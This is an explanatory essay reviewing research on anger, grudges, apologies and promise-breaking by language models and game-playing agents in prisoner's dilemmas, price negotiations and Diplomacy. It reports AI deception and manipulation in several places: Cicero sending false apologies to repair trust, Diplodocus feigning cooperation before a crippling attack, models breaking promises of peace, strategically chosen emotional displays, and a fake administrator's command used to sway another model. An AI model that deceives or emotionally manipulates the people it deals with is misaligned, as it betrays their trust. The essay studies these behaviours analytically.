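Shortening a repeated prisoner's dilemma tests promises better than threats, because a player loses points by cooperating in the last round but usually not by retaliating. Gemini's defections in very short games therefore show that its cooperation depended on there being later rounds, not that it would abandon a threat if carrying it out meant losing points. The observer's choice in *Outraged AI* is a better test of a threat, because the observer must give something up to punish and there is no later round. The models in that test punish against their present interest, whether because of an emotion-like state or a rule.

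Refusing to cooperate with an extorter is a closer equivalent in repeated games, since cooperating usually earns more than holding out. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models facing extortion mostly ended up near mutual defection, while ordinary models' results varied more. The reasoning models may have been rejecting unfair terms, much like someone who rejects $1 in the ultimatum game. But they also often calculated the payoffs for only a single turn, in which defecting always earns more. A model that ignores future turns in this way can refuse a profitable arrangement without resenting its terms.

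Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they hardly ever cooperated right after an opponent defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so only 0.3% of the time. But tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection either, and it resumes cooperating as soon as its partner does. Affonso also applies the label inconsistently, giving it to Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated after 2.8% of defections, but not to GPT-4.1, which did so after only 1.5%.

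The amount of history in the prompt limits how long a model can hold a defection against its partner. Payne and Alloui-Cros included at most the last 20 moves, so older defections could not affect the model directly. *The Memory Curse* (2026) argues that longer histories make models less inclined to cooperate. In one example, Llama 4 Scout could see only two past rounds and cooperated partly because it reasoned that undercutting its partner might start a cycle of retaliation.

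*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) offers a more direct way to study this. After each sentence of a model's reasoning, it estimates the probability the model assigns to its opponent always cooperating and how strongly the model leans towards defecting. If a model still leaned towards defecting after predicting that its partner would return cooperation, and lost points by defecting, that would be much better evidence of a grudge than a low rate of forgiveness.

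## Do emotional language models bargain better?

In one large experiment, telling a language model to be happy helped it close deals, while telling it to be angry made agreement almost impossible. A model might also sound angry because it has learned that angry messages get better prices, or because the other side has treated it badly. An emotion is *assigned* if the prompt dictates it, *selected* if the agent displays it for its effect on the other side, and *arising* if the bargaining itself causes it. Frank's theory is about arising emotions, but most experiments with language models have studied assigned or selected ones.

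### Buyers told to be angry

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over 350 real products, from groceries to houses. The same model played both buyer and seller, and each side was either neutral or assigned one of five emotions, for 36 combinations. In each round the seller named a price, and the buyer could accept it, reject it and end the talks, or keep bargaining. The five models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind today's best models.

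Half of the negotiations could not produce a valid deal, because the buyer's budget was 80% of the product's wholesale cost and the seller was not allowed to sell below that cost. In the other half, the buyer could spend 20% more than the retail price. Agents that followed their instructions could therefore agree at most 50% of the time.

| Buyer's emotion | Agreed | Buyer rejected | Ran out of rounds | Average discount when they agreed |
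|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30.27% | 40.82% | 10.1% |
| Neutral | 15.33% | 56.94% | 27.73% | 8.6% |
| Surprise | 13.09% | 55.73% | 31.18% | 8.0% |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 59.12% | 34.53% | 10.0% |
| Fear | 3.52% | 54.91% | 41.57% | 17.4% |
| Anger | 0.39% | 87.19% | 12.42% | 0.0% |

In negotiations where a deal was possible, buyers agreed at most 58% of the time when happy, 31% when neutral and 1% when angry. The true figures are a little lower because some agreements broke the buyer's or seller's limit. All five models showed the same pattern.

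Happy buyers also did best overall. If a failed negotiation counts as saving nothing, they saved an average of 2.9% of the retail price per negotiation, compared with 1.3% for neutral buyers and 0.6% for fearful ones. Fearful buyers got the largest discounts when they agreed to a deal, but they rarely agreed to one.

Sellers cut their prices about twice as much per round for angry buyers as for neutral ones, but talks with angry buyers lasted only about 6 rounds, compared with 11 for neutral buyers. If sellers make their biggest cuts early, shorter negotiations will show a larger average cut per round even when the total cut is no larger. Multiplying the average cut by the average number of rounds suggests that angry buyers got total cuts less than 20% larger than neutral buyers did, and that sad buyers got the largest total cuts. The most expensive houses also dominate these figures, because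 Luca and colleagues appear to have divided every average cut in dollars by the same price, about $1.5 million.

Angry sellers also cut their prices nearly twice as fast as neutral sellers, although their prompt told them to resist requests for discounts. So fast price cuts in this experiment are weak evidence that the buyer's anger works.

### Anger that doesn't stop

The angry buyers could credibly threaten to walk away, but they stayed hostile even when the seller yielded, so the seller could do almost nothing to keep them and had little reason to lower the price. Even if they rejected every offer in the half of the negotiations where a deal was impossible, they must also have rejected at least 74% of the time in the other half, where they could afford the full retail price.

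In the model by Battigalli and colleagues, a good enough offer leaves a person with nothing to be angry about. But the prompt assigned anger to the buyer before the seller had done anything, and told the buyer to show it throughout the conversation. This anger lacks the first mark of a commitment-like state because the other side's conduct doesn't set it off. It also keeps the buyer from accepting offers that would have served its purpose.

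Even when the researchers gave the models only the name of the emotion, angry buyers agreed in just 0.4% of negotiations and happy ones in about 29%. This test removed the original instruction for anger, which could have affected the results because it was written for a seller. It told buyers, who want discounts, to "resist aggressive discount requests". The word "anger" still stayed in the prompt however much the seller conceded.

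Another problem is that the prompt told buyers to pay as little as possible but not how bad it would be to leave with nothing, so a buyer that walked away had not clearly failed at its task.

### Warmth and dominance

A negotiator can be firm without ruining the negotiation. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) describes an MIT competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations overall. Some were only about the price of a chair, while others covered several issues, such as the terms of a lease or a job offer. A language model then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance.

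According to the researchers' fitted equation, the chance of agreeing on a chair rose from about 55% at the lowest warmth score to about 73% at the highest. Dominance had no measurable effect on that chance. Dominant agents could press for better terms and still accept a deal, while Luca and colleagues' angry buyers almost never accepted one.

When agents reached a deal in the negotiations over several issues, those with an extra 100 points of dominance earned about 41 more points out of roughly 1,800, while those with an extra 100 points of warmth earned about 61 fewer. But when failed negotiations are included, the warmest agents earned about 259 points more than the coldest, because reaching a deal mattered much more than its exact terms. In the chair negotiations, neither trait had a clear effect on the price.

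The prompts gave the model these traits, and the people who wrote the prompts may have chosen the traits for their effect. Nobody assigned warmth at random, so the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. For example, one prompt that scored zero for both warmth and dominance read "Be the worst negotiator possible".

### Do models concede to another agent's anger?

Emotional language models sometimes bargain better, depending on the emotion and the model they face. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain as buyers and sellers over 20 items from online classified ads. The sellers had no assigned emotion. Buyers assigned anger or disgust throughout often did better than buyers with no assigned emotion. As sellers, GPT-5 mini gave in to anger, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave in more to sadness and fear, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded to any of these emotions.

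This conflicts with the near-total failure of angry buyers in *Deal Me Maybe*. The two studies used different models, prompts and products, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. But anger can get a buyer a better price only if the buyer then accepts that price.

*Kiss up, Kick down* (2024) similarly found that GPT-4o tended to accept lower offers when a picture made its opponent look more aggressive, much as people can concede more to an angry face.

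However, a model that concedes to an angry buyer may be placating the buyer, as it would an angry user, rather than taking a threat seriously. Developers train language models to be polite and accommodating. DeepSeek's response to sadness looks more like sympathy than an attempt to save the sale, since a sad buyer isn't threatening anything. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could make some buyers angry about the price and others angry about something the seller can't change. A seller that concedes to avoid losing the sale should concede more to the first group.

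### Emotions selected for effect

*EvoEmo* also let buyers learn which emotions to display. Each buyer followed a table giving its chance of moving from one emotion to another, such as from anger to sadness. The researchers tested many of these tables, kept the ones that saved the most money in the fewest rounds, and combined and randomly altered them to make new ones. The evolved buyers beat both neutral buyers and buyers with one fixed emotion. But each new emotion depended on the buyer's previous emotion, not on the seller's latest offer, so a buyer could respond angrily to a generous concession.

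Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmoDistill*, trained an agent to take the state of the negotiation into account. It learned from recorded negotiations between language models about debt collection, disaster rescue, surgery scheduling and students' sleep schedules. Three of these sets of scenarios came from *EmoMAS* (2026), an earlier system that also changes its displayed emotion as it negotiates. The training had three stages:

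1. The researchers recorded 8,000 negotiations in each domain, with one side displaying randomly chosen emotions from a list of 28. A selector learned which emotion tended to work best at each point.
2. A small language model, with 7 billion parameters, learned to express the chosen emotion by imitating the best quarter of the recorded messages.
3. The small model then learned to favour messages that another language model had scored highly.

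The selector learned from a score for each negotiation:

score = total of *w* × (other side's concession − agent's own concession) + 2 for agreeing, or − 2 for not agreeing,

where *w* shrinks as the negotiation goes on. Concessions are measured as a share of the gap between the other side's opening position and the agent's target. If a debtor first offers to pay in 90 days and the collector wants payment in 30, moving to 60 days counts as a concession of one half.

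The researchers then tested the agent on 20 new scenarios in each domain. The figures below are the average percentage of its goal that the agent achieved, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Domain | Small model without this training | Small model with this training | Larger model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt collection | 8.8 | 72.2 | 5.0 |
| Sleep schedules | 15.0 | 52.6 | 45.9 |
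| Surgery scheduling | 40.3 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| Disaster rescue | 37.9 | 30.0 | 15.0 |

The training helped a great deal in debt collection but made the small model worse at disaster rescue. With only 20 scenarios per domain, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

Choosing emotions well accounted for only part of the gains. In debt collection, displaying random emotions raised the larger model's result from 5.0 to 40.6, and the trained selector raised it to 63.6. But in surgery scheduling, the same selection method lowered the larger model's result from 35.0 to zero.

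Long and colleagues also trained the small model for debt collection without any emotion labels. Its result was 38.4 instead of 72.2, mainly because it reached agreement only 50% of the time instead of 90%. The terms it did agree to were almost as good. So the labels helped, but "anger" might simply have served as an instruction to hold firm, in which case a label that named no emotion, such as "hold firm", would have worked as well.

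### Why selected anger is closer to mimicry

A display of anger doesn't mean that the agent will carry out a threat. The selector chooses an emotion again at every turn, so the agent can switch from anger to gratitude as soon as gratitude seems likely to work better. Someone who is really furious can't switch so easily, so the agent is closer to a mimic.

The agent's policy is fixed after training, so it would still be committed if it had learned to refuse every low offer. But the scoring rule discourages walking away, even though it gives the agent a strong reason to look angry. If the debtor gives in completely, that adds at most 1 point to the collector's score, while failing to agree makes the score 4 points worse than agreeing.

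As with Frank's mimics, the trick should stop working if the other side learns that the anger is empty. The trained agent did nearly as well in debt collection against two unfamiliar opponents, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, scoring 68.9 against each, but it scored only 13.3 against a much smaller model. None of these opponents learned from one negotiation to the next, so the experiment doesn't show how long the advantage would last against one that did.

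### Can anger arise from the bargaining?

The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, in which Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had language models argue about a jersey that a buyer had ordered online for a sick nephew. The two sides disputed issues such as a refund, a bad review and an apology until one of them accepted an offer or walked away. Each model had an assigned personality but no assigned emotion. They ran 250 disputes with each of four models, used a classifier to measure the anger in every message, and compared the results with 248 disputes between people.

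The models' messages were angrier than people's, and their anger varied less from one dispute to another. Average anger on the researchers' measure was about 0.29 for people, 0.47 for GPT-4.1, 0.50 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.65 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini walked away from 53% of its disputes. Claude almost never did, so anyone who took its angry messages as a sign that it was about to leave would nearly always have been wrong. The averages can't show whether any one model was more likely to walk away when it was angrier than usual.

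It is also unclear whether this anger arose from the bargaining. The models received much the same instructions as the human role-players, and the story begins with a customer and a seller who already have a grievance. The models may have been acting out the anger their roles implied, whatever the other side wrote. Researchers could check by keeping the story the same and changing only how reasonably the other side behaves.

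A newer model shows that losing ground doesn't always provoke anger. In one negotiation from *TERMS-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 was selling a product and had no assigned emotion. It lowered its price from 55 to 34.9 over seven rounds, then accepted 29.72. It stayed friendly throughout and thanked the buyer for staying engaged.

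## What follows a betrayal when AI agents play Diplomacy?

An agent that breaks a promise in Diplomacy faces lasting retaliation if researchers have programmed its victims to retaliate. Language models play the game without such a rule and break many of their promises, but there is much less evidence about how their victims respond.

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, which determine how many armies and fleets each can keep, and a player wins by holding 18. In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate freely before they move, mostly in private. Then they all write down their orders, which take effect at the same time.

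Players need allies because every unit is equally strong. As Bachrach and Kramár explain in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (2022), if a red unit and a blue unit both try to enter Paris, neither gets in. If a second red unit supports the first, red takes the city. A unit can also support another player's unit, and much of the negotiation is about who will support whom.

Diplomacy creates a commitment problem because its rules don't penalise broken promises. Suppose Germany promises to support England's attack on Sweden. Germany's fleet can carry out only one order, and when Germany writes that order, it may prefer to take an unguarded province. England must submit its orders without knowing this, so it discovers the broken promise only when its attack fails. England may still have many turns left to take revenge, or to decide that it needs Germany's help again.

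### Agents programmed to hold a grudge

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, took agents that had learned to play Diplomacy without communicating and let them make contracts about the next turn. Two agents could agree not to attack each other in one version, or agree on all the moves each would make in the other. The agents simulated what might happen under different contracts and looked for ones that would benefit both sides.

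When nobody could break a contract, agents that made detailed ones won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate. Peace contracts gave a smaller advantage of up to 56%.

The researchers then introduced agents that could break their contracts. A Simple Deviator agrees to a contract and then moves as if it hadn't. A Conditional Deviator assumes its partner will keep the contract and looks for the move that best exploits this. Against agents that always kept their word, the Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often.

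One of the two defences Kramár and colleagues tried, the Binary Negotiator, refuses to make any more contracts with an agent that has broken one. This reduces the advantage of breaking contracts, but it is hardly a grudge. A calculating agent would also refuse, because a contract with a partner that keeps breaking them is worth little.

A Sanctioning Agent goes further. For the rest of the game, it chooses the move with the highest value of

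its own chance of winning − α × the deviator's chance of winning,

where α sets how much it cares about hurting the deviator. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1, so the agent will give up one percentage point of its own chance of winning to take more than one point from the deviator.

For example, suppose one move gives the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. An agent that maximizes only its own chance of winning picks the first. The Sanctioning Agent picks the second, because 17 − 15 is more than 20 − 25. This lowers its own chance by 3 percentage points and the deviator's by 10. If somebody has to win, the other five players' combined chance rises by 13 points.

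When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than Sanctioning Agents did. The deviators broke a contract whenever doing so gave them even a slight advantage, so they made enemies early and then had to play most of the game against them.

An agent could do better by waiting longer before it cheats. Kramár and colleagues built a Learned Deviator that keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tested different thresholds for these conditions in games against six Sanctioning Agents and kept those with which the Deviator won most often.

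The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts. When it betrayed someone, it did so on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted an average of 101 turns. It won only 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent. If every game had one winner, it would win about 14.5% of games and each of its opponents would win about 14.3%. It won 53.1% of the games in which it broke a contract, but it waited for favourable positions, so it would probably have won many of those games anyway.

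These results support the claim that a readiness to retaliate, even when doing so harms the retaliator, can keep other agents honest. But the Learned Deviator considers whether its opponents can still hurt it, so even a permanent grudge stops deterring it once they are too weak.

Bachrach and Kramár call the Sanctioning Agent "an opponent with a grudge". The description fits quite well, since the agent's hostility is directed at one player, follows that player's misconduct and lasts until the end of the game. It can also lower the agent's own chance of winning. But the response is cruder than the anger in Battigalli and colleagues' model, because the hostility is the same whether the breach is trivial or ruinous. The offender also cannot do anything to end it.

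A Sanctioning Agent also gives no warning, because until somebody breaks a contract with it, it behaves exactly like an agent that would never retaliate. The Learned Deviator could not recognise a Sanctioning Agent. It was careful because its designers had tuned it against them.

The agents didn't develop the grudge themselves either, and they might not keep it if they could learn. Kramár and colleagues found that punishing hurts the punisher more when many agents break contracts, which gives a Sanctioning Agent a reason to stop. As in the example above, the punisher bears a loss while players that do nothing share the benefit. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, and suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might help sustain cooperation.

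### Cicero's promises and excuses

Kramár and colleagues' agents could exchange only formal contracts, but Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary English. It combined a language model with a planning system that chose its moves. According to Meta AI, it played 40 games against 82 people and sent an average of 130 messages per game.

Cicero was honest in a narrow sense. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* explains that Cicero's language model always tried to communicate what the planner intended. But the planner could change the plan before orders were due. A member of the team, posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero didn't always do what it had discussed but never deliberately lied to an opponent.

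So Cicero's promises were closer to forecasts than to commitments. Cicero reported its current plan truthfully and then did whatever its latest plan required.

Cicero's designers had a practical reason to keep it from lying. Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked with Meta, told Vice in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that it played better when it didn't lie. Its training data included many human lies, whose influence on the language model had to be overcome.

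In an account collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, another expert involved in the project, said that Cicero usually went silent when it planned to attack an ally. It generated honest messages about the attack, but a filter rejected them because sending them would have been bad strategy.

After a move that annoyed an ally it still planned to work with, Cicero often opened the next round by writing that it was sorry it hadn't seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from human players, who often say the same after going silent. People often accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, unless Cicero used it on them repeatedly.

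The apology therefore repaired trust, but not because Cicero regretted the move. Cicero had stayed silent because its filter blocked the messages, not because it had missed anything, so the apology was also false. Although Cicero was built to be honest about the moves it planned, it could still mislead people about earlier ones.

Another Meta agent, Diplodocus, did something similar in a version of Diplomacy that forbids communication, so players have to show their intentions through their moves. In one game, it played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Diplodocus moved into one of his home supply centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units when this served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took these moves as an offer to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

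Diplodocus behaved like one of Frank's mimics, whatever its planner was calculating. The pointless support looked convincing because it used up orders, but those orders were worth very little compared with what Diplodocus gained from the attack.

Cicero's response to betrayal is harder to establish. On Meta AI's page, people connected with the project credit its success partly to its patience and focus, which is consistent with a player that doesn't pursue revenge, but they don't compare its moves before and after a betrayal. Dharna and colleagues note that both agents learned partly from human play, so they could have learned some human vengefulness too.

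One later study did compare players' messages with their moves. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) describes 24 games between Cicero and people, with more than 27,000 messages. Researchers converted the messages into a structured form to check whether players who promised support had given it. The resulting paper, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), reports that Cicero consistently outplayed people. Later researchers have read its results as showing that Cicero won mainly through better tactics, not better communication. If so, Cicero's victories provide little evidence about whether honesty or a forgiving style helps a player win.

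### How often do language models break promises?

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets language models play full-press Diplomacy without special training. They tracked the promises of four models that each played France in eight games, mostly against small Mistral models. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in the model's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them.

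These are the percentages of each kind of promise that the models broke:

| Model | To defend or not attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit or position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Average rates per game ranged from 35.2% for Gemini to 51.2% for Kimi. Duffy and colleagues think the pattern suggests that models understand how a promise limits their strategic options, because they mostly keep the promises that restrict them least.

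Incompetence could produce the same pattern. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a player that leaves its units where they are keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise of support. With an early version of the prompt, Mistral Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time. The game also rejected 6–14% of orders as invalid across the models that Duffy and colleagues tested, so a model could break a promise of support because it didn't know how to write the order.

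The first two columns are better evidence of betrayal, since breaking a promise of peace or neutrality usually requires doing something. They also account for most of the difference between Kimi and Gemini. Kimi made more promises to join attacks, which every model often broke, but with Gemini's mix of promises and Kimi's own rate of breaking each kind, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

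The judgments are rough. When Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three settings, its judgments agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

In one game, Kimi was France and a small Mistral model was Italy. Kimi demanded that Italy withdraw two armies, offered peace if it did, and threatened to turn its whole army south if it didn't. Italy did everything Kimi asked, and Kimi invaded about a year and a half later in game time. In its private notes, Kimi discussed only the advantages of the attack, not its promise of peace.

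### Do models forgive an enemy that apologises?

After each round of negotiation, Duffy and colleagues' software prompts each model to label every other player as enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or ally. The researchers score these labels from −2 to 2.

A model may label another player an "enemy" even when that player has done nothing wrong. Nearly every model sharply lowered its ratings of other players as it gained supply centres, though Claude Opus 4 was an exception. The other players' ratings of the growing power remained more neutral. A winning player has to take territory from someone, so the label may simply identify its next targets. A label that isn't triggered by misconduct lacks the first mark of a commitment-like state.

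Good relations may also restrain a model. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues suspected that it was reluctant to attack its allies. Its lead over Kimi was 3.1 points in games without communication but only 0.65 in games with negotiation, which fits their suspicion. However, banning communication also stops Kimi from making threats and promises, so o3's lead could have grown because Kimi did worse.

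Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion directly in a game where all six other powers, played by Mistral Small, considered Turkey an enemy. They gave the model playing Turkey one round of negotiation to improve these relationships and assigned it a method: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake administrator's command. They ran each method 20 times with each model that played Turkey, and counted any move away from "enemy" as a success.

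Apologies and lies worked much better than reason, empathy or fairness. But even lies succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 31% for a fake command telling the other model that it had to obey. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1 were the most persuasive models.

The result doesn't show that an apology repairs relations after a betrayal, because Turkey hadn't betrayed anyone. The researchers had assigned the hostility, and their prompt described Turkey as the victim of an alliance determined to destroy it. Mistral Small may have been responding to polite language, much as the sellers in the previous section may have been placating angry buyers. The test also measured only whether the labels changed, not whether the other powers stopped attacking.

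Successful human players also apologise often, though probably not because apologies work so well. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,000 online games between people. Players who apologised more in a given year of the game tended to gain more supply centres that year (correlation 0.18). Apologising might have helped them, but a player who has just taken someone's territory also has more to apologise for. All eight tactics in the study correlated positively with gains, partly because players who gained more also wrote more.

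Li and colleagues then had three fairly small models reply to messages from 1,000 points in these games. The models offered less reassurance than people and said less about their own thoughts and feelings. Human players teased each other, held old agreements against each other and sometimes sounded spiteful, as in "as long as they die, I'm content". The models almost never wrote like that. Training them on messages from successful players brought their use of apologies and compliments closer to people's. But the models wrote only one reply at each point and had no stake in the game, so their mild tone doesn't show how they would react to being betrayed.

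### Where would a language model keep a grudge?

During a game, a language model can remember a betrayal only if its prompt contains a record of it. Duffy and colleagues' software puts several records in the prompt: the relationship labels, the model's goals, recent entries from a private diary and a list of earlier orders. The model also gets a warning that it won't see the full negotiations when it writes its orders, and an instruction to pass on whatever its "future self" will need.

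A lasting grudge could therefore come partly from the software. The diary preserves the accusation, and the model sees the same label every turn until it changes it. Asking for a label might even encourage hostility, just as asking models about their emotions made them punish more in *Outraged AI*. But the model still decides what to write in the diary and how to act on it later. A forgiving player could read "Italy attacked me in 1906" and still cooperate.

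People also use records to sustain old grudges, so a model's grudge may be real even if it depends on a diary. The test is still whether the model would hurt Italy when Italy was no longer dangerous and peace would benefit the model more.

Researchers could separate the model's contribution from the diary's by removing the diary and the labels but leaving the list of past orders, or by giving one model's diary to another model. If any model that read the diary retaliated to the same degree, the text would explain most of the grudge. Duffy and colleagues don't report games without the diary. They did find that models wrote more successful orders when the prompt for writing them left out the list of earlier orders, but they didn't measure whether this also changed how models treated a player that had betrayed them.

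Their promise tracking has a similar gap, because it records whether France broke its word but not what France's victims did next. Their software can replay a single turn up to 120 times, which could help fill this gap. Researchers could replay the turn after a betrayal with and without the betrayal in the record. To distinguish revenge from a counterattack that is simply the best move, they would also need to estimate how each set of orders affected the victim's chances of winning, as Kramár and colleagues' agents do.

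Duffy and colleagues describe one victim in detail. Kimi was playing Turkey, and o3, as Russia, demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi gave up the city, although the researchers thought it could have defended itself. On the next turn, o3 took Constantinople and moved on Ankara. Kimi kept asking for cooperation until o3 had captured its last supply centre, then agreed to disband its remaining fleet.

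Duffy and colleagues contrast this with Kimi's ruthless treatment of Italy and suggest that Kimi submits to stronger models. Two games are weak evidence for that, particularly since Kimi was winning one and losing the other.

Kimi's farewell message to o3 may contain a trace of revenge against Italy. Kimi passed on information about Italy's plans and remarked that Italy had betrayed their partnership. Duffy and colleagues treat this as help for the player that had just defeated Kimi, but it was also a way to hurt Italy. Turkey was already finished, so Kimi lost nothing by sharing the information.

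## Do trained agents show anything like guilt or loyalty?

Some language models apologise for betraying a partner and then cooperate, while others apologise and defect again. It is less clear whether the ones that cooperate have anything like guilt. Guilt should restrain someone who is tempted to cheat and, if he cheats anyway, make him repair the damage. O'Connor (2016), in *The Evolution of Guilt*, used evolutionary game theory to show how guilt can benefit the person who feels it, both before and after bad behaviour. Later simulations have mostly studied what happens after the bad behaviour.

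### Guilt as a self-imposed cost

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) gave simulated agents a count of their own wrongs. When the count reaches an agent's guilt threshold, the agent can reduce its own payoff by γ to lower the count. This loss represents an apology or self-punishment. In the main version, guilt-prone agents reach the threshold after a single defection.

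These agents don't learn from their own rewards. The researchers wrote the strategies, and agents tended to copy whoever was earning more. Three of the strategies matter most:

- Shameless defectors always defect and never feel guilty.
- Repeat offenders pay γ every time they defect, but go on defecting.
- Reformers defect in the first round, pay γ, and then cooperate.

Suppose a game lasts ten rounds, and each time an agent cooperates, it loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. If reformers feel guilty whatever their partners do, shameless defectors exploit them. A reformer that meets a shameless defector cooperates nine times, so it loses 9 points plus the guilt penalty γ, while the defector gains 18. In the simulations, shameless defectors took over whatever the value of γ.

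The researchers then made guilt depend on the partner. A reformer now felt guilty only if its partner had cooperated or had visibly paid for its own defection. Against a shameless defector, it just kept defecting, and both got nothing. Two reformers still defected once, but then cooperated for nine rounds and earned 9 − γ each. Reformers had the advantage over both kinds of defector when

*c* < γ < (*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*),

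where *c* is the cost of cooperating, *b* is the benefit to the partner and *n* is the number of rounds. Here, γ has to be between 1 and 9.

The lower limit on γ keeps out repeat offenders, who could otherwise get a partner to cooperate by displaying guilt at little loss to themselves. If γ is 0.5, a repeat offender gains 18 points from a reformer and loses 5 to guilt, leaving 13, while two reformers get 8.5 each. If γ is 1.5, the repeat offender is left with 3 points, while two reformers get 7.5 each.

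These limits come from comparing two strategies at a time. When all the strategies competed, reformers were the most common only if γ was between about 1 and 1.5. That range widened to between about 1 and 5 when the benefit of cooperating was four times its cost. Guilt also helped agents less if they felt it only after several wrongs, because they wasted more rounds before they reformed.

Selection works against guilt more strongly here than against anger in the earlier models, because γ reduces the payoff that determines whom others copy. But the model also favours guilt by assuming that reformers will change their behaviour once they have incurred γ. It doesn't test whether guilt prevents cheating in the first place, since every reformer starts by cheating.

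### When does guilt have to be visible?

A reformer needs to know whether its partner feels guilty, which may take effort to find out. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, deducted points for this effort. Agents that ignored their partners' guilt avoided the deduction, so they did better than attentive agents and began to replace them. Shameless defectors then exploited the inattentive agents, and attentive ones could later replace the defectors. When any agent could meet any other, guilt evolved only in attentive agents, and only if the deduction was small. In the ten-round game above, with γ just over 1, attentive reformers had the advantage over shameless defectors only if the deduction was below about 0.73 points.

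Inattentive guilt, which doesn't respond to whether the partner feels guilt, could survive when agents dealt only with their neighbours in a network. It needed clusters of cooperators and other guilt-prone agents, which gave it some protection from defectors. It did best in networks where a few agents had many connections, provided that the benefit of cooperating was four times its cost.

In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) studied mimics, which they call fakers. In their model, guilt-prone agents cooperate but sometimes defect by accident. They apologise when this happens and forgive partners that apologise. Fakers defect on purpose every time and then apologise. Each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

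If everyone believed every apology, a faker would get 3 points a round, minus the points lost by apologising. Two guilt-prone agents get about 2 points each a round and rarely need to apologise, so faking would be unprofitable only if an apology took away more than 1 point. But if partners detect one fake apology in twenty and never trust that faker again, losing about 0.05 points per apology is enough, assuming relationships last 20 rounds on average and ignoring accidents.

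Making agents give up more points to apologize made guilt more likely to evolve when fakers were very convincing. Of the amounts Rosenstock and O'Connor tried, 0.4 points worked best when 95% of fake apologies succeeded, and 0.2 worked best when 90% did. When fakers were less convincing, requiring any points made guilt less likely to evolve, because it mainly hurt agents who apologized honestly. Requiring points for an apology can therefore partly substitute for guilt that others can see. Neither the requirement nor visible guilt explains how guilt could start among defectors, since a population that always defected remained stable throughout.

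### Do language models cooperate after apologising?

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested apologies in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had just ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, gave a reason, and could send a message of up to 30 words. Both then saw what the other had done and chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

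The researchers scored the game in penalties, so lower numbers were better. A lone defector got no penalty and its victim got 10. In the standard version, each player got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, and two other versions changed these figures. The study produced 8,640 game records. In 7,680 of them, the models also read about an earlier round and who had apologised after it.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had supposedly defected, and rarely otherwise. Claude's apologies depended less on whether it or its partner had defected. Mistral often apologised after its partner had cheated it, which is hard to describe as guilt because Mistral had done nothing wrong.

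These are the rates of cooperation in the next round when the model had apologised and the apology was free:

| Model | Only the model had defected: model cooperated | Only the model had defected: victim cooperated | Both had defected: model cooperated | Both had defected: partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
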